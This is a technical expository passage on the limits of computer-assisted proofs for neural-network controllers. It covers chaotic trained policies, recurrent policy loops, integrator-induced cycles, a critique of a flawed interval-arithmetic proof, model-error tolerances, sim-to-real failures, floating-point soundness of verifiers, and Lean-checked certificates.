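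The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, unlimited time and counters that can grow without bound. A real pendulum has a limited speed, but bounding the state does not remove the problem. Schilling and Zimmermann cite an earlier result by Siegelmann and Sontag for networks whose units stay between 0 and 1, which can store a counter in ever finer digits. On a real computer the state has finitely many digits, so the question is decidable in principle. But a pendulum state stored as two 64-bit numbers has about 10³⁸ possible values, too many to check one by one.

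For some machines, including those with several linear modes, Schilling and Zimmermann show that a program can always confirm a failure if one exists. It computes the reachable set after one step, two steps and so on until one of these sets contains a bad state. If the system is safe, this search may never end. The theorem only rules out a method that works for all controllers, so proofs about particular controllers, such as those in the previous section, are still possible.

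### Why a list of orbits cannot finish the job

Proving orbits one at a time cannot replace covering the state space, because a chaotic system can have infinitely many periodic orbits. For example, the map x → 4x(1 − x) sends each half of the interval from 0 to 1 onto the whole interval. After p steps, 2ᵖ pieces therefore each stretch over the whole interval, and each piece contains exactly one point that returns to where it started.

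So 2ᵖ points have a period that divides p. For p = 3 there are eight: two fixed points and the six points of two cycles of length 3. For p = 80, the longest period that Alonso Mozo and colleagues treated, there are about 10²⁴. Even a complete list of these orbits would miss the typical behaviour, because they all repel, and the trajectory from almost every starting point wanders over the interval for ever without settling on any of them.

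A Morse graph avoids the counting by putting the whole chaotic set into one block. Safety then depends on where that block lies, and chaotic motion can be harmless if it stays near the target.

Trained policies seem to produce chaotic motion. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault estimated Lyapunov exponents for three algorithms (SAC, TD3 and DreamerV3) on seven simulated tasks. They shifted the state by 10⁻⁴, followed the original and shifted trajectories for 1,000 steps, and measured how fast they separated. A positive exponent means that small differences grow exponentially.

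On the three easier tasks (moving a point, balancing a pole and swinging one up), SAC and TD3 had negative exponents and DreamerV3 had small positive ones. On the standing, walking and running tasks, which have 18 state variables, all three algorithms had positive exponents, but the sum of all the exponents was negative. This combination indicates chaotic motion on a bounded set. Without control, the largest exponent was zero, so the policies introduced the instability.

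DreamerV3's exponent for walking was 0.16 per step, so a small difference in state grows by a factor of about 1.17 per step, and a difference of 10⁻⁴ reaches 1 after about 57 steps. The walking policy still scored 949 out of 1,000, and DreamerV3's pole-balancing policy scored 979 while its state kept moving around near upright. For such policies, it might be possible to prove that the state stays in a safe region, even though a proof that it converges to one orbit would fail.

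Young and Pugeault also trained DreamerV3 with a penalty on the spread of its predicted trajectories. This lowered the exponent on six of the seven tasks, but only the task of moving a point ended with a negative exponent. All these figures are averages over 20 starting states per trained policy. They don't prove that the motion is chaotic or establish where it can go from other starting states.

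### Policies with memory

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, a later study of policies with memory, found the opposite pattern. It measured how fast small differences grow over 1,000 steps. The rates were mostly negative for policies trained on mazes and a jumping game, meaning that the differences shrank, and positive for untrained networks. These results do not contradict those for walking robots, because the games reset after every episode while the policy keeps its memory, and the repeated resets give that memory a regular rhythm to follow.

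The study uses the Banach theorem to explain the loops. Suppose the network repeatedly receives the same sequence of T inputs, and each update shrinks distances between memory states by a factor λ below 1. One full round then shrinks them by a factor of λᵀ, so the memory converges to a single cycle.

The assumptions of periodic inputs and contraction both need more support than the study provides. The inputs depend on the policy's own actions, so they are periodic only once the behaviour has settled. To test for contraction, the study linearized one maze policy at 50 points along its loop, ignoring the inputs, and found that every eigenvalue indicated local contraction. The theorem requires distances under a single metric to shrink throughout a region, which eigenvalues at separate points do not guarantee.

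Other measurements fit the explanation. The loops closed to within about 10⁻⁵ per episode, and most policies soon returned to their loop after a disturbance. Recovery took much longer in Bossfight and Bigfish, two games with many moving opponents. The study leaves tasks without episodes for future work.

Its search for loops started from 100,000 random memory states and fed each the same recorded inputs. Some of the resulting loops were stable but produced actions that did not match the inputs, so they could not persist in the real game. Different tasks also had different loops, much as several attracting orbits coexist in the language-model map. A random search of this kind cannot show that it has found every loop, so a list built from one could miss many.

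A proof covering every starting state would have to include the controller's memory as well as the machine's state, because the same position can lead to different actions depending on that memory. The DreamerV3 policies of Young and Pugeault have a recurrent state of 4,096 numbers, which brings the total to 4,114 with the walker's 18 variables. A grid with 100 cells per axis would have 10⁸²²⁸ cells, and even one with two cells per axis would have more than 10¹²³⁸.

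## From the simulated map to the real machine

Every proof so far concerns a simulator. A real machine also has a closed-loop map, at least approximately. Its computer reads the sensors at fixed intervals, say every 0.05 seconds. After each reading it runs the policy and holds the motor torque constant until the next one, while the rod moves continuously. This map takes the state at one reading to the state at the next, and one step of the simulator approximates it.

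A proof about the simulator therefore carries over to the real machine only if the integrator's error is small enough and the masses and friction in the program match the real ones. The policy must also receive the true state, and the network on the machine must compute the same function as the network in the proof.

The integrator's error is the easiest of these to bound. Gravity and full torque accelerate the pendulum by at most 21, so the error in the angle after one explicit Euler step of length h is at most ½h² × 21. With h = 0.05, this is 0.026 radians, and the error in the speed is at most 0.15. With h = 0.001, the bounds drop to about 0.00001 and 0.00006.

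Cyranka and colleagues use the same time step h for the integrator and the policy, so halving h also makes the policy act twice as often. To approximate a particular machine, one would keep the machine's control interval and take many small integration steps within each interval.

### A cycle created by the integrator

An integrator can hide a failure, as the pendulum's training simulator apparently did, and it can also create one. Marek Rychlik gives an example from March 2026 in *The Evolution of Computer-Assisted Proof In Analysis*:

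x₁′ = −2x₁ − x₁²/(1 + x₂⁴)

x₂′ = −30x₂ − x₂²/(1 + x₁⁴)

From the starting state (1, 1), both variables fall steadily to zero. The system is stiff, meaning one variable changes much faster than the other. After 0.1 time units, x₂ is already below 0.05.

Heun's method takes a trial Euler step, then steps again from the same starting point using the average of the rates at the two ends of the trial step. With h = 0.1, it moves x₂ from 1 to 2.39, then to 5.23, 7.80, 3.35 and 6.47. Eventually x₁ shrinks to zero and x₂ repeats a cycle that the differential equations do not have: 4.61, 7.21, 3.97, 6.97.

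The step size is to blame. Near zero, Heun's method multiplies x₂ at every step by

1 − 30h + ½(30h)²,

which is 2.5 for h = 0.1, whereas the true factor is 0.05. The rest point at zero therefore repels nearby states in the simulator. Any step below 1/15 would make it attract them again. If the constant 30 increases while h stays the same, the cycle's period doubles repeatedly and the simulated motion eventually becomes chaotic.

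### A capture proof with gaps

Rychlik tries to prove that a whole square of starting states, with x₁ and x₂ between 0.78 and 1.22, ends up in the false cycle. The program covers the square with small boxes and applies Heun's method to each in interval arithmetic. It splits any result wider than 0.1 and repeats. It counts any box that comes close to one of the cycle's four states as captured and drops it. It moves any box that comes close to the x₂ axis onto the axis, which keeps the number of boxes down. The number of boxes peaks at 9,752 after four steps and reaches zero after seven.

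A second run starts from a neighbourhood of each of the four states. It is meant to prove that trajectories cannot leave these neighbourhoods.

The printed code does not prove either claim. It counts a box as captured after checking only the box's left edge and the midpoint of its height, so parts of the box can lie far outside the neighbourhood. For example, the neighbourhood of the state at 7.21 reaches from 5.91 to 8.51 along the axis, and one step stretches that segment over the range from −0.94 to 6.54. The code still accepts the image because its midpoint is close enough to the cycle. The neighbourhood also contains the state (0, 8.312), which Heun's method sends to the origin, where it stays.

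Moving boxes onto the axis is also a mistake, because a state with x₁ = 0.3 does not move exactly like the state beside it on the axis. A sound program would widen the box until it touches the axis, but this one replaces the box with its projection.

The theorem also gives the neighbourhoods a radius of 0.1, but the code uses 1.3. With the larger radius, they cover the axis from 2.67 to 8.51, including a fixed point near 6.18. A trajectory could therefore enter them without converging to the cycle.

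The conclusion is still very probably true. On the axis, Heun's method maps the interval from 3.9 to 7.23 into itself, so a trajectory that starts there never comes near zero. The cycle's multipliers are about 0.46 along the axis and 0.45 across it, so the cycle attracts nearby states. Repairing the proof would require testing whole boxes, widening them instead of projecting them, and using neighbourhoods that the map sends into themselves.

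### How much model error an existence proof can absorb

The contraction test for periodic orbits can tolerate small errors in the model. Suppose the true map differs from the simulated one by at most e at each state of the computed orbit, and its derivative differs by at most d throughout the trial ball. Then each entry of G(x̄) changes by at most e, so Y grows by at most ‖A‖·e. The derivative of the Newton-like operator changes by at most ‖A‖·d, so Z1 grows by that amount, while Z2 stays the same.

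A suitable radius exists whenever

(1 − Z1)² > 2·Y·Z2.

For the period-2 orbit of x → 3.2x(1 − x), take an orbit computed so accurately that Y and Z1 are practically zero without model error. If we measure vectors by their largest entry, ‖A‖ is 3.472 and Z2 is 6.4 × 3.472 = 22.22. The condition becomes

(1 − 3.472d)² > 154.3e.

This gives the following limits:

| Error in the derivative, d | Largest tolerated error per step, e |
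|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0065 |
| 0.05 | 0.0044 |
| 0.1 | 0.0028 |
| 0.2 | 0.0006 |
| 0.288 | 0 |

An inaccurate guess for the orbit lowers the limit. With the two-digit guess (0.51, 0.79), the limit for d = 0 drops from 0.0065 to 0.0045.

These limits are cautious. If the derivative is exactly right, the true map is 3.2x(1 − x) + c for some constant c. This map has a period-2 orbit for every c above −0.0656, so the orbit still exists under a negative error ten times as large as the proof allows.

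The allowed error shrinks quickly as a multiplier approaches 1. For μ = 3.01, where the multiplier is 0.96, the same calculation allows an error of only 0.000028. This is a problem for simulated machines, whose cycles often have a multiplier close to 1. The theorem used by Cyranka and colleagues has no term for model error, and with one added, it might allow very little error for the pendulum orbits.

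The same kind of error budget can give guarantees for a whole region of starting states. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) replaces a controller that repeatedly plans a few steps ahead, which is too slow for some machines, with a neural network. The original design tolerates control errors up to a set bound, so its safety and stability guarantees still hold if the network's error stays within that bound along the trajectory. With random disturbances, the result becomes probabilistic.

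### Covering a range of parameters

Nobody knows a rod's mass or a motor's strength exactly, so a useful proof should cover every value in a range. The calculation above already does this for a narrow range. If μ is between 3.18 and 3.22, the map differs from the map at μ = 3.2 by at most 0.005 at the two orbit states, and its derivative differs by less than 0.014 near them. Both differences are within the allowance, so a period-2 orbit exists for every μ in the range.

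Over a wider parameter range, the orbit moves too far from any single guess, so Alonso Mozo and colleagues let the guess and the matrix A vary with the parameter as polynomials of degree 16. They then bound Y, Z1 and Z2 for all parameter values at once. If these bounds satisfy the usual inequalities, the theorem gives an orbit for every value in the range, and the orbit varies continuously with the parameter.

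They used this method to trace where period-2 orbits of the predator-prey model reach a multiplier of −1. One calculation covers the parameter κ from −16 to −13, and five more extend the range to −31. Joining two neighbouring pieces requires checking that they describe the same solution where they meet, by comparing the balls in which each solution is unique. The method fails at a fold, where two solutions merge and the derivative stops being invertible.

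Each pendulum proof with a free step size establishes an orbit at only one value of h, so it does not cover a range of values in this way.

A proof over a range of parameter values also assumes that the parameter stays constant throughout the motion. It would cover a robot arm with an unknown but constant load. If the arm picks up or drops something during the motion, the closed-loop map changes and the theorem no longer applies. Tariq and colleagues' recomputed regions for faulty actuators have the same limitation, since each assumes one fixed error.

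### Friction, noise and delay

Xu and Tran's experiments with a cart and pole in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* show how much a good simulator can leave out. They modelled their laboratory machine in detail and simulated it using a fourth-order integrator with steps of 0.01 seconds. One policy, trained only to balance the pole, worked on the machine straight away and recovered from taps that tilted the pole by up to about 14 degrees.

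A second policy, trained with TD3 to swing the pole up, worked in simulation but broke the real machine in about two seconds. The motor voltage jumped from −6.5 to 9.1 within 0.02 seconds. The cart slipped as it changed direction, and its plastic wheel broke. The same violent switching appeared in simulation when Xu and Tran added moderate noise to the simulated states and voltages.

They then smoothed the voltage with a filter that moves it only one thirtieth of the way to the commanded value at each step. They also varied the motor and friction constants during training. Only one of the policies they trained this way and tested on the machine worked. Its training had varied three motor constants by up to 5 percent. Policies trained without variation reached the upright position in all 100 noise-free simulations but never came close on the real machine. The policy with the best simulated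 return, about −915, didn't reach the upright position even in simulation. The successful policy had a return of −1,371, and it typically took 15 to 40 seconds on the real machine to do what took two seconds in simulation.

Each of these effects breaks a different assumption of an orbit proof. Dry friction changes direction abruptly when a wheel reverses, so the true map can have a jump where the simulated one is smooth. A slipping wheel follows different equations from a rolling one. A small e is not enough in either case, because the derivative error d is large or undefined at the switch. The filter is easier to handle, but its output depends on the previous voltage, so the state used in the proof must include that voltage.

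Noise rules out an exact periodic orbit, since the state never repeats. If the orbit attracts nearby states, one can prove that the noisy state stays near it. For the logistic map with μ = 3.2, suppose each step adds an unpredictable error of at most 0.001. A trajectory that starts on the period-2 orbit then stays within 0.005 of the orbit's states forever, because the map shrinks old errors faster than new ones accumulate. No such result holds for a repelling orbit, even if a proof locates it very precisely.

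Delay also enlarges the state, since the machine is still carrying out old commands when it receives new ones. With the made-up pendulum policy, u = −10θ − 2ω, under explicit Euler with h = 0.05, the upright position still attracts nearby states if the torque arrives one or two steps late. With a delay of three steps, or 0.15 seconds, it repels them, because the largest multiplier has size 1.02.

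### The network that actually runs

Orbit proofs treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds after every operation, usually to 32 bits and sometimes to 16. The choice of precision can noticeably affect a controller. *Precision Switching Schedule for Efficient Control Implementations* (2026) describes a method that switches automotive controllers between the two precisions while they run. On average, this took 26.5 percent less time than using 32 bits throughout, and control performance was 27.6 percent better than with 16 bits throughout.

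*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests whether rounding can invalidate a proof about a network. The paper uses a program that certifies image classifiers by proving that changing an image by less than a given amount cannot alter the network's answer. Other researchers had formally verified the program, but only for networks that compute without rounding.

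For three ordinary 32-bit networks, Murray found false certificates, all for tiny changes between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the sizes users care about, Murray found false certificates only after deliberately altering the networks by adding huge constants that cancel in exact arithmetic but leave large rounding errors. One altered network still classified 98.33 percent of test images correctly, and the program certified 9,549 of 10,000 images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For another network, 7.9 percent of the certificates were false.

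The function a network computes can depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers, as well as on the precision. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, found that none of the verifiers they tested reliably covers a deployed network's behaviour.

These experiments concern classifiers, but the difficulty is worse for proving that a controller has a periodic orbit. A rounded network's output changes in tiny jumps, so it has no useful derivative and the contraction test does not apply. The argument for bounded noise still applies if someone can bound the rounding error in the torque. An attracting orbit of the exact map then has a narrow tube around it that the rounded system never leaves.

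Murray shows how to compute such a bound for a ReLU network over a whole ball of inputs. On a simple digit-recognition task, allowing for rounding reduced the share of images that were both certified and correctly classified from 95.40 to 95.31 percent. On a harder task with colour photographs, the share fell from 35.95 to 27.52 percent. Both figures use extra measurements made before deployment to tighten the bound.

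Another approach is to verify the network's program code directly, with rounding included. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) ran eight general-purpose program verifiers on 912 test problems. CBMC gave the most correct answers, with 375 right and 69 wrong in its best configuration. ESBMC, in its default configuration, gave no wrong answers but answered only 162 problems. CBMC's mistakes were all false alarms, but PeSCo wrongly reported between 10 and 27 false properties as true, depending on how it modelled the mathematical library functions. These tools are not yet a dependable way to check a controller.

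### The software behind a proof

A computer-assisted proof can also fail because of a bug in the software. Cyranka and colleagues train their controllers and search for bad motions in Python, then prove the orbits in Julia because they found no suitable interval library for Python. Their theorems therefore concern the Julia versions of the controller and the simulator. A mistake in copying the controller from Python to Julia would give a correct proof about the wrong controller. The proofs also rely on two Julia packages, one for interval arithmetic and one for derivatives, and on the compiler and the processor.

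The search for a candidate does not have to be reliable, because a bad candidate can only make the test fail. The search can therefore safely use a neural network or any other unreliable tool.

A proof assistant, like the one Wang and colleagues used for the contraction theorem, reduces the amount of software one has to trust. It would have rejected the false claim in Rychlik's code that trajectories never leave the neighbourhoods. Rychlik acknowledges using Google's Gemini to help draft the paper and optimize the code, but nothing indicates where the errors came from.

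Murray checked the theory of rounding errors in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier that produced the reported results is a separate Python program that has not been formally verified.

In *Rigorously Certified Neural-Network Computation of Nonlinear Water Waves at Near-Machine Precision* (November 2026), Shavit, Wang and Buckmaster produced a formally checked certificate for a neural network's solution. They trained networks to satisfy the equation for a wave that travels without changing shape. Starting from a known type of steep ripple, they used the networks to find waves that, as far as they know, nobody had computed before.

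The proof does not involve the network itself. Shavit and colleagues converted one wave profile into a constant plus 150 cosines, refined it with Newton's method, and fixed its coefficients as exact fractions. The equation has the form B(y) = 0, so the size of B(y) measures how far the profile y is from solving it. At sampled points, this error was at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. An interval calculation on a grid of two million points, with bounds for the gaps between points, proved that the error is below 1.78 × 10⁻¹³ everywhere. The calculation took about three hours.

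The last step is a proof in the proof assistant Lean. The proof assumes two results of the interval calculation, the error bound over a single wavelength and a bound that keeps a denominator in the equation away from zero. It then shows that the error bound holds along the whole wave, and Lean checks the final comparisons between exact fractions. A general library, also checked in Lean, contains the mathematical estimates behind the method. But Lean does not repeat the interval calculation, so a bug there could still invalidate the result.

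This matters because a language model helped substantially with both the interval code and the Lean proofs. Shavit and colleagues argue that the result does not depend on the model's reliability, since interval arithmetic and Lean check its work. This is right for the Lean proofs, but a wrong formula in the interval code could go unnoticed. They describe that code as too long and delicate for ordinary peer review to check line by line, and have published it with its inputs and logs so others can rerun it or write an independent version.

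The certificate also does not prove that an exact wave exists. It bounds the error of the candidate, called G(x̄) in orbit proofs. An existence proof would also need an approximate inverse A and bounds like Z1 and Z2.

A fully checked orbit proof for a trained controller would need formal versions of the interval calculation, the simulator and the network, as well as the contraction theorem. Shavit and colleagues cite TorchLean, a 2026 project that formally defines neural networks and their derivatives in Lean and could supply part of this.
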